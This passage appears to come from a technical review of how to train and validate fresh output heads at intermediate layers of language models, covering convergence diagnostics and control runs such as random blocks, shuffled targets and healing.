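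Heads made of only a matrix tended to diverge, and those that converged had high losses. Adding normalization prevented this, likely because hidden states differ in size between depths. One step of Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, and the 13B model's hidden states have 5,120 coordinates. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a step can therefore shift a token's score by about 0.5 if the coordinates have size 1, but by about 5 if they have size 10. Normalization keeps their typical size the same at every depth.

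Among the designs that trained properly, larger exits reached lower losses, and deeper exits reached lower losses than shallower ones of the same design. The height of the loss-versus-depth curve therefore depends on the size of the exit, even when the frozen blocks and the text stay the same.

Pan and colleagues trained the feed-forward exits once from random weights and once from weights copied from the original model. The copied exits had much lower losses early on, especially at deeper positions. By the end of training, the random ones had nearly caught up, and benchmark scores showed no significant difference. However, the comparison covered only exits with a feed-forward sublayer. A plain linear head, which has only its large matrix to adjust, may take longer to make up for a random start.

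The tuning text also changed the results. When the exits were tuned on instruction data (questions with model answers) instead of general web and book text, losses started higher and ended lower. Pan and colleagues attributed this to the cleaner and less varied text. But these exits did worse on benchmarks and sometimes answered in the wrong format. Depth curves are comparable only if they were measured on the same text and their heads were trained on the same text.

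Pan and colleagues tried giving more weight, in the second half of training, to tokens that an exit was already confident about, but this made no obvious difference to benchmark scores. Equal weights are better for a depth curve anyway, because the curve averages over hard tokens too. They also unfroze the blocks of the 7B model after tuning and trained everything together. The early exits' losses kept falling smoothly, while the final exit's loss dropped quickly and then stayed level. This suggests that frozen blocks limit the exits, although the exits also got more training in that run.

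Pan and colleagues used the same settings for every model size, and they caution that the 70B model might have needed larger batches and more text. This could partly explain a difference between the curves of a small and a large model.

### Later recipes and their choices

In *L3*, Tseng and De Sa (2026) used the closest later match to this method. They trained a new normalization and a new V-by-d matrix after every layer of two models with 2.6 billion active parameters. They call this a tuned lens, although it has no translator.

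Other successors to EE-Tuning use larger exits. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) uses Balcony, a 2025 method by Jamialahmadi and colleagues that adds a transformer layer at each exit and trains it to match the full model's predictions. The study compared models pretrained with random layer skipping to models pretrained without it. At all three sizes, from 270 to 906 million parameters, the models trained with skipping had lower losses at their exits, even though the exits were added after pretraining and the blocks stayed frozen. So pretraining affects how well predictions can be read from the middle of a model, and training a good exit does not remove the difference.

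| Study | Trained part | Target | Training text | Optimizer and peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | fresh heads and larger exits | true next token | 1.3 billion tokens | Adam, 0.0001 |
| Tseng and De Sa | fresh heads | full model's probabilities | 4.2 million tokens, 500 passes | AdamW, 0.0003 |
| Wei and colleagues (AdaDecode) | d-by-d matrices | full model's probabilities | the model's own answers, 100 passes | Adam, 0.005 |
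| Belrose and colleagues | translators | full model's probabilities | 66 million tokens | SGD with momentum, 1.0 |

The choice of target has two effects, which are easiest to see in the gradient. At one position, the gradient for the head's row v is

(q_v − y_v) h,

where h is the normalized hidden state, q_v is the probability the head gives to token v, and y_v is the target. If the target is the true next token, y_v is 1 for one row and 0 for all the others, so a row gets a push upward only where its own token comes next. If the target is the full model's distribution, every row has a positive target at every position. Were the full model's probabilities exactly right, both targets would give the same gradient on average, and the full model's would simply be less noisy. That makes it attractive when text is scarce.

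The two targets, true tokens and the full model's probabilities, lead to different heads where the full model is wrong. A head trained on true tokens can even predict plain text better than the full model, particularly if the full model is a chat model whose predictions have shifted away from plain text during fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues suggest a similar reason why their early exits beat the full model on some benchmarks. The simplest rule is to train on the target that matches the measure being plotted, which means true tokens for cross-entropy and the full model's probabilities for agreement with the full model.

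There is little evidence on which training target works better. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that exit heads consistently did better when trained on true tokens, but judged them by how often their top token matched the full model's, which ignores the rest of the distribution.

When the full model is the target, the direction of the KL divergence also matters. Belrose and colleagues minimize the divergence from the full model to the readout, which is convex in a new head's weights. The formula in Tseng and De Sa's appendix reverses the two distributions, which makes the divergence non-convex. With a two-token vocabulary, the reversed divergence levels off at a finite value as the head's score for either token grows, whereas a non-constant convex function on a line must grow without limit in at least one direction. Training with the reversed divergence is therefore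 not guaranteed to find the best head, however long it runs.

The learning rate needs attention at every depth. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found that performance was quite sensitive to the output head's learning rate, and proposed halving it. Those experiments trained whole models, but there is no reason to expect a head trained on a frozen model to be less sensitive. Results in *LatentLens* suggest that the same training recipe may not work at every depth. Its translators for image tokens improved one model's readouts at early layers, but at layers 24 to 31 the share of interpretable readouts fell by 31 to 44 percentage points. The translators started as identity matrices, which should already be nearly right that close to the final layer, and weight decay should have limited their drift. The cause is unclear, and the training did not optimize interpretability.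 An untrained readout is still a useful baseline at late depths, because if a head starts as a copy of it and ends up worse, something went wrong in training.

*SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) trains one linear map per layer for ten passes over the text and keeps the version with the lowest validation loss. Applying this rule separately at each depth limits overfitting but doesn't prevent training from stopping too soon. If the last version has the lowest loss, the head probably needed more training.

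### Why a convex problem can stay unsolved

Training a new head is a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima, but it can take far longer to converge than researchers usually let it run. Belrose and colleagues report, without giving figures, that new heads needed larger batches and more steps than translators and still often performed worse. Unless the difference comes from where each readout applies normalization, the cause is unfinished training or overfitting.

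Near its minimum the loss is roughly a quadratic bowl, steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. With a learning rate η, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in direction i by

1 − ηλ_i,

where λ_i is the curvature in that direction. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, because steps that are too long overshoot and grow. If η is 1/λ_max, the error in direction i takes about λ_max/λ_i steps to shrink to 37% of its starting value.

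For an output head, the curvature of the loss depends on how much the hidden states vary, and they vary far more in some dimensions than in others. Salfati found that after block 3 of the smallest GPT-2, 2 of the 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance. If those two share the 90% equally and the other 766 share the rest equally, each of the two has about 3,400 times the variance of each of the others. Gradient descent would then need about 3,400 steps to shrink the error in one of the 766 dimensions to 37% of its initial value, and about 16,000 to shrink it to 1%.

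The low-variance directions are also too important to ignore. When Salfati projected the hidden states between blocks 3 and 8 onto the 8 directions with the most variance, which hold about 95% of the total, perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. With 256 directions, which hold about 99.9%, it was still 145. Later blocks read the projected hidden states in this test, so a newly trained head might be affected less, but the result is a reason not to assume that the low-variance directions contain only noise.

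Normalization brings every hidden state to a similar length but barely changes these proportions. Without normalization, curvature also grows with the square of the hidden state's length, so doubling the length cuts the largest stable learning rate to a quarter. Giving each weight its own step size, as Adam does, helps, and so does scaling every coordinate to the same variance, but neither removes correlations between coordinates. Multiplying the hidden states by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix removes these correlations and gives every direction the same variance. The matrix can be merged into the head's weights after training, but multiplying by it also amplifies any noise in the directions that had the least variance.

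Rare tokens slow training in a similar way. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analyze a close relative of the head at k = 0: a linear model that predicts the next token from the current one, trained with a squared loss. There, the curvature of the weights belonging to a current token is simply that token's frequency. By Zipf's law, the r-th most frequent token is about 1/r as frequent as the most common one, so after t steps the error in its weights is

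(1 − 1/r)^t ≈ e^(−t/r)

times what it was at the start. The 10,000th token needs 10,000 steps to get as far as the most common tokens get in a few. To come close to the minimum, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary. For sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, the number grows only with the square root, which makes it about 100 times faster at common vocabulary sizes. Experiments on web text matched both predictions.

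*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) found that gradient descent makes slow progress on rare classes even in a linear softmax model, and that Adam consistently does better. A new output head is a linear softmax model whose classes are the possible next tokens, including rare ones, so plain gradient descent is a poor choice for training it. Plain gradient descent does work for translators, which leave the vocabulary matrix unchanged.

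No optimizer can make up for missing examples. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) reports that the 5,000 most frequent tokens account for almost 99% of occurrences in the mathematical reasoning text it examined. If the same held for Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary, the other 123,000 rows of the head would share about 1% of the positive examples, an average of about five each in 66 million tokens. Pairs of rare tokens are even scarcer. Kunstner and Bach estimate that, with a vocabulary of 30,000, the rarest token would follow itself about once in a billion tokens, even if tokens occurred independently.

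### How poor training looks like missing information

Let B_k be the lowest cross-entropy that any linear head could reach at depth k on new text, and e_k the extra loss that comes from training the actual head too little or on too little text. The curve shows the sum, L_k = B_k + e_k. The improvement between two depths j and k is then

L_j − L_k = (B_j − B_k) + (e_j − e_k).

If the extra loss is the same at every depth, it shifts the whole curve up without changing its shape. But if it is 0.5 nats at depth j and 0.1 nats at depth k, the blocks in between appear to reduce the loss by 0.4 nats more than they actually do.

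Salfati's experiments on Mistral 7B show how easily this error can turn into a finding. Heads with a normalization, started as copies of the original, trained for 500 steps on 8,192 tokens:

| Block | Match with the full model's top token, untrained copy | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.5% | 30.2% |
| 23 | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| 27 | 33.7% | 49.4% |

The head at block 15 stayed at about 30% after longer training on the same text. From this and a test on GPT-2, Salfati concluded that about 30% of tokens are computationally easy. But the training text had only 8,192 tokens, and Mistral 7B's vocabulary has about 32,000, so at least three quarters of the head's rows had no positive examples. A linear classifier with 4,096 inputs can sort roughly 8,192 points into two arbitrary groups without error, so such a head could come close to memorizing its training text. Consistent with memorization,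 the heads were often confident about wrong predictions, and even with a confidence threshold of 0.95, stopping early saved only 6.4% of the computation and raised perplexity from 11.3 to 15.6.

A larger run on three models, with 866,000 tokens and 10,000 steps, reached 35% to 53% agreement. Salfati therefore describes the 30% ceiling as a limit of the training data. But this run appears to have fine-tuned the blocks too, so it does not show how much agreement would have risen from training the heads alone.

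More training does not help if there is too little text, and this may also be a problem for Tseng and De Sa's heads. Each head has about 369 million weights (a vocabulary of 180,000 times a hidden state of 2,048 numbers) and trained for 500 passes over 4.2 million tokens, so it could overfit. Using the full model's probabilities as the target reduces this risk, since each position then carries information about every row of the head's weight matrix. But they don't say whether they computed their curve on held-out text, so we can't tell how much of the agreement would carry over to new text.

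A poorly trained output head can miss information even at the last layer of a model, where a good linear readout exists. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, trained 12-block transformers from scratch and fitted new next-token probes at every layer. At the last layer, the probe's loss was 3.69 nats, compared with 2.865 for the model itself and 5.24 for a bigram baseline, so the probe missed roughly a third of the model's improvement over bigrams. Kim concludes that linear probes miss part of what the model uses. These probes did, but the model's own head is also linear once it has normalized the hidden state, so the gap can't be a limit of linear readouts in general.

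The two losses are not exactly comparable. Kim's probes distinguish only the 8,192 most frequent tokens and put all others into one class, which makes their task easier and the gap, if anything, too small. The probes were trained on the first 512 positions of each sequence, with 12 passes over the training data, and tested on the next 512, where the hidden states draw on more context than any in training. Either of these training choices could account for some of the gap. The protocol required the last probe to do worse than the model's own head, which is a sensible precaution against leaked answers, but an undertrained probe passes this check easily.

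The extra loss probably differs by depth. A copied head starts much closer to a good solution near the top of the model. In Salfati's experiment, it already matched the full model 33.7% of the time at block 27, compared with 5.5% at block 15. With no training, the depth curve is the logit lens curve. After a little training, it keeps some of that shape, so early depths look worse than they are and late blocks seem to contribute more than they do. A random start removes this bias but makes training slower. However the head is initialized, outlier dimensions that appear partway up the model can make some depths harder to train than others.

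### Convergence checks

The most direct way to check whether the heads have converged is to train every head with several token budgets, each double the last, and plot held-out loss against budget at each depth. Each budget needs a complete run with its own learning-rate schedule, because the loss in a single run often flattens near the end when the learning rate has fallen almost to zero, and this looks just like convergence.

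A small gain from the last doubling of the training budget doesn't show that a head is fully trained either. If the extra loss from incomplete training falls as a power of the budget, each doubling's reduction in loss is a fixed fraction r of the one before, and the total reduction still to come is the last one times r/(1 − r). For example, if one doubling lowers the loss by 0.10 nats and the next by 0.06, r is 0.6 and further training could lower the loss by about 0.09 nats, more than the last doubling did.

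*Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) gives an example of a nearly converged head. The study took models that run the same blocks repeatedly and refitted parts of them after an alteration had lowered their accuracy. On one task, refitting only the head's matrix recovered 25% of the lost accuracy after 30 steps, 32% after 300 and 34% after 3,000. Refitting the normalization and the last looped block as well brought accuracy to 99.6%, compared with 76.1% for the matrix alone. The plateau therefore probably reflects the limit of a linear readout, and many more steps would hardly have raised it. On another task, recovery was 36% after 100 steps, 31% after 300 and 42% after 1,000, even though each figure is a median over six seeds. Because recovery can fluctuate this much, doubling the number of training steps only once can give a misleading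 picture of whether a head has converged.

Repeating the training with several seeds shows how large such fluctuations are. But if every run starts from the same copied weights, they may all stop equally far from the minimum, so repetition won't reveal undertraining. Comparing runs that start from copied weights with runs that start from random ones is a better test. On a convex problem both should reach the same loss, so a lasting gap in their loss on the training text means that at least one hasn't converged.

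The gradient provides another check on whether the head has converged. With true next tokens as the target and no weight decay, the average of (q_v − y_v) h over the training text is zero for every row v at convergence. If the head has a bias term, the average probability it gives each token then also equals that token's frequency in the training text. Comparing the two for common, mid-frequency and rare tokens takes a few minutes and shows which part of the vocabulary still needs training.

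Finally, the features of the curve that a study reports should stay the same when the training budget doubles. At a minimum, the order of the depths from worst to best should not change, but this is a weak test because losses usually fall with depth however badly the heads are trained. Suppose the losses at depths 8, 16 and 24 are 4.10, 3.60 and 3.20 nats, and doubling the budget lowers them to 3.85, 3.55 and 3.19. The order is the same, but the larger drop has moved from between depths 8 and 16 (0.50 against 0.40) to between depths 16 and 24 (0.36 against 0.30). A study that names the blocks where prediction improves most should therefore compare the sizes of the drops at both budgets, and keep doubling the budget until the order of the drops by size stops changing.

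## Control runs that separate the blocks from the head

A depth curve has several possible explanations, even when the heads are fully trained. A loss of 4.4 nats at depth 4 depends partly on word-pair statistics, which a head can learn from the current token alone, and partly on the context that any four blocks would mix in. Only the rest reflects what these particular blocks learned in pretraining. A control run changes only one part of the setup, so the difference between the two losses estimates what that part contributes.

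All the symbols below stand for cross-entropy in nats on held-out text, and every fresh head gets the same amount of training.

| Symbol | Blocks | Head |
|---|---|---|
| L(k) | first k pretrained blocks, frozen | fresh |
| L_orig(N) | all N pretrained blocks, frozen | original |
| L_rand(k) | k random blocks on the pretrained embeddings, frozen | fresh |
| L_shuf(k) | first k pretrained blocks, frozen | fresh, with shuffled targets |
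| L_heal(k) | first k pretrained blocks, trained further | trained with the blocks |
| L_scratch(k) | k blocks trained from random weights | trained with the blocks |

### A fresh head on the whole model

The simplest control is a fresh head at depth N, trained exactly like the others. It reads the same blocks as the original head, so the retraining effect

R = L_orig(N) − L(N)

comes from the head alone. A positive R usually means that the fresh head has adapted to the kind of text it was trained on. There can be a good deal of room for this. Dau and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B was overconfident on general text even with all 28 blocks in place, and that dividing its scores by a temperature of 1.29 gave the best fit. A fresh head could beat the original there without any change in the blocks. A negative R suggests that the fresh head trained too little or overfitted, as Kim's last-layer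 probes may have done when they scored about 0.8 nats worse than the model's own head.

If R is about as large as the drops in the curve, the drops are not safe to interpret. The danger is greatest when a study uses fresh heads at every depth except N and takes the last point from the original head. The last step of the curve is then

L(N−1) − L_orig(N) = [L(N−1) − L(N)] − R,

so with R = −0.8 the last block seems to lower the loss by 0.8 nats more than it does. Using a fresh head at depth N as well avoids this jump. Subtracting R from the whole curve would not be a sound correction, because the benefit of adapting to the text, or the harm from poor training, can differ by depth. A small R is also weak evidence of good training if the head started as a copy of the original, since R was then zero before training began.

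### A fresh head on the embeddings alone

A fresh head at depth 0 has only the current token to go on, so its loss is the baseline for the rest of the curve. The context gain,

C(k) = L(0) − L(k),

is the improvement over this one-token baseline. If C(k) is close to zero, the score at depth k is no evidence that the blocks have used the context. (GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, so its head at depth 0 also receives the token's place in the text.)

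A table of bigram counts from the same training text, smoothed to allow for unseen pairs, gives an independent check on L(0). The head can only approximate such a table because its scores for all possible current tokens form a V-by-V matrix of rank at most d. If L(0) is far above the table's loss, this rank limit or poor training is making C(k) too large at every depth.

A study that leaves out depth 0 can credit the blocks with information already in the embeddings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes linear probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. If that study had started at block 1, the blocks would have seemed to supply most of the model's geographic information.

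### Fresh heads on random blocks

Blocks can lower the loss without having learned anything. In a newly initialized block, attention is spread almost evenly, so each position receives roughly an average of the earlier tokens, passed through random matrices. A linear head can learn from that average that a text is about cooking, for example, and raise the probability of "oven". The pretrained gain,

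G(k) = L_rand(k) − L(k),

removes this effect by comparing pretrained blocks with the same number of random ones. If G(k) is near zero, the score at depth k gives no sign that pretraining improved those blocks.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) studied how much random blocks can do by freezing the blocks of two-layer transformers at their initial weights and training the embeddings, the output matrix or both. Training only the output matrix is closest to training a fresh head on random blocks. The figures below are median accuracies over ten random starts with a hidden size of 1,024.

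| Task | Output matrix only | Embeddings and output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 199, unseen pairs | 0.4% | 100% |
| Finding the value stored beside a given marker | 17.7% | 100% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 27.3% | 100% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 92.3% | 100% |

On the first task, training only the output matrix gave 47.9% accuracy on the training pairs but did no better than guessing on unseen pairs. The head had memorized answers, which is one reason to compute G(k) on held-out text. Zhong and Andreas attribute the perfect scores in the last column to trained embeddings that steer the hidden states into a few directions in which the random blocks already compute something useful. A fresh head on frozen embeddings can't steer the hidden states this way.

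They also trained language models on simple children's stories. When only the embeddings and output matrix were trained, a model with random blocks of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64 nats and wrote largely grammatical text. A fully trained model reached 1.35. Without trained embeddings, the random blocks would probably have done worse than 2.64. Two random blocks did better than four, so L_rand(k) need not fall with depth. Similarly, in the Pythia experiment, the share of variance explained fell from 45% at the embeddings to 38% after the last random block.

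For its random model, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the pretrained embeddings and randomized only the blocks. This makes G(0) zero, so any gain at greater depths comes from the blocks. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, instead trained the embeddings in both the pretrained and the random model. On a test of who did what to whom, scored from 0 to 100, the pretrained blocks scored 12.1 points higher than the random ones in the smallest of four models and 18.6 points higher in the largest. However, Griffiths and Musolesi acknowledge that embeddings trained this way can adapt to the blocks above them, so frozen embeddings are the better choice for a depth curve.

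The size of the random weights also matters. Very small weights barely change the hidden state, so L_rand(k) stays near L(0) and the pretrained blocks look better by comparison. Fadlon and Bar (2026), in *How Much Pretraining Does Structured Data Need?*, drew random weights with the same standard deviation as the pretrained ones. Shuffling the entries within each pretrained matrix would match the whole distribution of values. If G(k) differs greatly between these two methods, a study should report both results.

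*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests random rotations of the hidden states as a comparison. This is useful for testing a fixed readout, but it can't affect a fully trained fresh head. If Q is a rotation and the normalization divides by the root-mean-square size, then

norm(Qh) = Q norm(h),

and a head UQᵀ on the rotated states gives exactly the same scores as U on the original ones.

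One random model may be unusually good or bad. With B of them, the probability of a result at least as good as L(k), if the pretrained blocks were no better than random ones, is estimated as

p = (1 + number of random models with a loss of L(k) or less) / (B + 1).

p can reach 0.05 only with at least 19 random models. This test can overturn a result that looks solid. In the same paper, probes on every layer of BERT, an older text model, classified the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies. Training 19 sets of full-size heads would take a lot of compute for a large model, but three random models at a few depths are enough to see whether G(k) is large compared with the variation between random models.

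Increases in G(k) are harder to interpret than G(k) itself. The gain can grow between two depths because the loss with random blocks rose, even if the loss with pretrained blocks did not fall. A cleaner test of block k is to keep the first k − 1 blocks pretrained, randomize only block k and train a new head on its output. If the loss is about the same as L(k), the improvement at that depth doesn't depend on what block k learned.

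### Shuffled targets and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model with recurrent layers. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary received a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Context gives no help with such labels, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. Selectivity is the difference:

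selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's slightly higher accuracy on the real task may therefore have come from its greater ability to memorize.

Selectivity also reversed the order of the layers:

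| Linear probe on | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layers on ELMo's embeddings | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| First layer of ELMo | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| Second layer of ELMo | 96.6% | 31.4 |

Probes on the second layer are less accurate than probes on the first and hardly more accurate than probes on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that first-layer probes do well because they can more easily identify the word and look up its usual label. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on information the model has added from context.

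This control does not transfer well to next-token prediction. Suppose we assign each token v a different random "next" token C(v). After normalization, all embeddings have the same length, so the dot product of an embedding e_v with itself is larger than with any embedding that points in another direction. Setting row C(v) of the head to c·e_v therefore gives the correct token the highest score, and raising c pushes its probability toward 1. At depth 0, a fresh head can learn any such table perfectly. At greater depths, its loss on the control measures how easily it can identify the current token. Selectivity would then be higher for a block that made the current token harder to identify, even though that token is useful for predicting the next one.

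Other researchers have criticized control tasks for similar reasons. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for the control task is a pure memorizer. It proposes instead measuring how much information is lost when a function is applied to the hidden states, but Belinkov cites later work that found the two criteria almost equivalent. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the model scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of the probes tested. A comparison with randomly initialized models suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels rule out any help from the hidden states.

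For a depth curve, it is more useful to shuffle the real next tokens, and there are two ways to do this:

- **Across all positions.** No head can then do better on held-out text than predicting each token at its overall frequency. If one does, the targets have probably leaked into the input, for example through an indexing error. If the training loss falls well below this limit, the head is memorizing. Salfati's heads, trained on only 8,192 tokens, would be good candidates for this test.
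- **Among positions with the same current token.** This keeps the bigram statistics but removes the link to the rest of the context. L_shuf(k) should then be close to L(0). If it is higher, the head has more trouble learning even simple word-pair statistics at depth k than at depth 0, and the difference L_shuf(k) − L(0) gives a rough idea of how much that inflates L(k). Where this difference is as large as the drops in the curve, the curve's shape may partly reflect how easy each depth is to read.

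Shuffling labels within groups can also control for other confounding factors. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The advantage averaged about 0.28 for the Llama model and 0.26 for the Qwen model, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

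### Training the blocks to finish the job

In the full model, the first k blocks never had to produce a prediction by themselves. A high L(k) could mean that k blocks are too few for the task, or that these blocks leave the final steps to the rest of the model. Healing the truncated model helps to tell these apart. After the fresh head has trained, the researcher unfreezes the k blocks and trains them together with the head. The finishing gap,

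F(k) = L(k) − L_heal(k),

shows how much better those blocks predict when they no longer have to prepare input for later ones. If F(k) is large, a high loss at depth k is not evidence that the task needs more blocks. Healing also adds training, so the full model needs the same treatment, and F(N) shows what the extra training does without any truncation.

In a related experiment, Dau and colleagues took a recurrent model that normally applies its blocks eight times and trained it for 1,000 steps to predict after a randomly chosen number of applications. Its loss after one application fell from about 2.84 to 1.70 nats, while its loss after all eight rose from 1.44 to 1.58. The same amount of ordinary training barely changed the difference between one application and eight. Most of the original difference therefore came from how the model had been trained, rather than from a limit on what one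 application could do.

Another control is a k-block model trained from scratch, with loss L_scratch(k). If L_scratch(k) is below L(k), the small model predicts better than the first k blocks of the large one, which again suggests that those blocks mainly prepare information for later blocks. The difference L_scratch(k) − L_heal(k) estimates how much the pretrained weights still reduce the loss after healing. The comparison is fair only if the small model is trained on enough text with a well-chosen learning rate.

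The learning rate alone can decide whether a model trained from scratch solves a task. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained 32-layer transformers from scratch to follow a chain of up to 15 links through a shuffled list. None of five runs solved the task at a learning rate of 0.001, four did at 0.0003, and only one did at 0.0001. The training objective also affected where the answer took shape. In a model trained at 0.0003 with the usual loss on the final output, probes could not find the intermediate links of a four-link chain in the first 25 layers, then found them all between layers 26 and 30. When they added a loss at layers 8, 16 and 24 and used the higher learning rate, the links appeared gradually. A small model trained from scratch therefore shows what k blocks can do, but it may solve the task quite differently from the first k blocks of a large model.

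Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, healed truncated models with a short finetuning run, then measured how much text a single input vector could make each frozen model reproduce exactly. For Qwen3-8B, the limit was 119 tokens with only the first block, 625 with the first eight and 774 with all 36. They argue that this trend reflects the capacity of the blocks because every truncated model got the same finetuning, but the same finetuning may not repair every truncation equally well. SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced 404 tokens with four of its 24 blocks and only 335 with all of them, which contradicts their claim that capacity always rises with depth. The complete model apparently got no extra training, which might explain its lower result. The study also has no models trained from scratch, so it can't show how much of the capacity came from pretraining.

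Another option is to keep all N blocks but replace the top N − k with randomly initialized ones before training the whole model further. The model stays the same size, and only the number of blocks that start with pretrained weights changes. Fadlon and Bar did this with Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on classification tasks. On tabular data, such as credit records, keeping more than the first one or two pretrained blocks helped little. On ordinary text, accuracy generally kept rising as they kept more pretrained blocks, although it leveled off early on one of the three datasets.

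The amount of further training affects these results. Fadlon and Bar compared fully pretrained blocks with fully random ones and found that pretraining helped on tables mainly when there were only a few hundred training examples. Random blocks did about as well with the full datasets. Long healing runs can also hide what the pretrained blocks contributed, so a study should report L_heal(k) for more than one training budget.

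Reporting the differences between these controls separately avoids the confusion that a single combined score can cause. Griffiths and Musolesi divided the advantage of frozen pretrained blocks over random ones by the advantage of a fully fine-tuned model over random ones. This score fell from 0.60 in their smallest model to 0.47 in their largest, even though the pretrained advantage grew from 12.1 to 18.6 points, because the advantage from fine-tuning grew faster.

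### An example where the controls reverse the result

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a 24-block model whose original head has a loss of 3.12 nats, so R is only 0.02.

| Depth k | L(k) | L_rand(k) | G(k) | L_heal(k) | F(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.20 | 5.20 | 0.00 | 5.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4.40 | 4.50 | 0.10 | 3.70 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 4.10 | 4.50 | 0.40 | 3.45 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 3.60 | 4.50 | 0.90 | 3.25 | 0.35 |
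| 24 | 3.10 | 4.50 | 1.40 | 3.05 | 0.05 |

L(k) falls fastest over the first four blocks, by 0.20 nats per block compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the later ones, but four random blocks achieve 0.70 of the same 0.80 nats. The pretrained gain therefore grows more slowly over the first four blocks than afterward, at 0.025 nats per block compared with 0.06 to 0.08.

Healing corrects a different mistake, underestimating how well four blocks can predict. It lowers their loss from L(4) = 4.40 to 3.70, which the frozen model reaches only somewhere between depths 8 and 16. Extra training as such accounts for almost none of this improvement, since F(24) is only 0.05.

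The first four blocks may have learned to prepare information that later blocks can use but a linear head can't, so these results don't show that they learned almost nothing. Testing whether they did prepare such information requires interventions on the full model.

### The Depth Control Protocol

In September 2026, Dau and colleagues published a set of controls for studies that truncate a model and keep its original head. Their main test case was Sona, a recurrent model with 542.8 million parameters that they had trained on mathematics for much less time than usual. Sona has 16 ordinary layers followed by two "reasoning blocks", each applied four times in a row. Keeping only the first of these eight applications raised the loss by 1.4251 nats. Most researchers would attribute the whole increase to the missing depth.

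The protocol splits the difference by running Sona in four ways:

| Applications run | Loss |
|---|---|
| The first only | 2.64 |
| The first, repeated to make eight | 1.96 |
| The first four, with the fourth repeated to make eight | 2.00 |
| All eight in their normal order | 1.22 |

Going down the table, the steps account for 47.9%, −2.8% and 54.8% of the 1.4251 nats. Dau and colleagues attribute the first share to the number of applications, the second to having distinct iterations of the first block, and the third to combining both blocks in the right order. The middle share was +0.5% in a later checkpoint of the same model, which suggests it is roughly zero. When they ran only the last k applications, the loss was 2.36 for the last four and 1.94 for the last two, so more applications did not always help.

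A separate control measures how badly the original head fits the truncated model by dividing all the scores by a temperature T, refitted at each depth. For Sona, the best T was 1.45 after one application and 0.91 after eight. Refitting reduced the difference in loss from 1.43 to 1.06 nats, so miscalibration accounted for 25.6% of the difference. This share overlaps with the other three, so it can't be added to them. It is also a lower bound, because a single temperature can correct only one kind of mismatch.

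Dau and colleagues then tested the temperature control on models for which they already knew the answer. They trained three versions of Sona that differed only in the number of applications used during training. Miscalibration accounted for 23.5% of the difference in the version that always used eight, −3.7% in the one that used one to eight, and 11.8% in the one that used five to eight. All three results fell on the predicted side of a 5% threshold set beforehand. In the version that always used eight, the share was close to zero early on and grew with training, so incomplete training alone doesn't explain it.

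The same problem occurs in ordinary decoders. On general text, the best temperature for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was 1.91 with 4 of its 28 blocks and 1.03 with all of them, and recalibration accounted for 16.5% of the difference in loss. The best temperature was almost 1 at full depth, so truncation rather than unfamiliar text must have caused most of the change. Recalibration accounted for 8.0% of the difference on mathematical text and 3.3% in a run that started from 7 blocks.

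The smallest of these shares may not be reliable. In the run that started from 7 blocks, recalibration appeared to raise the loss at 21 blocks from 5.51 to 5.60, although fitting a single temperature should almost never raise the loss. In another recurrent model, Huginn-0125, a temperature of 0.96 appeared to lower the loss by 0.1 nats, although such a small adjustment should change it by less than 0.01 nats. The original and recalibrated losses may have been measured on different documents.

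Repeating a block is a meaningful control only if the model shares weights between applications. Sona's blocks learned to take their own output as input. In an ordinary decoder, block 14 has only received the output of block 13, so running it on its own output creates a different model. When Dau and colleagues kept 14 blocks of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and repeated the last one until the total was 28, the loss rose from 9.44 to 15.12 nats.

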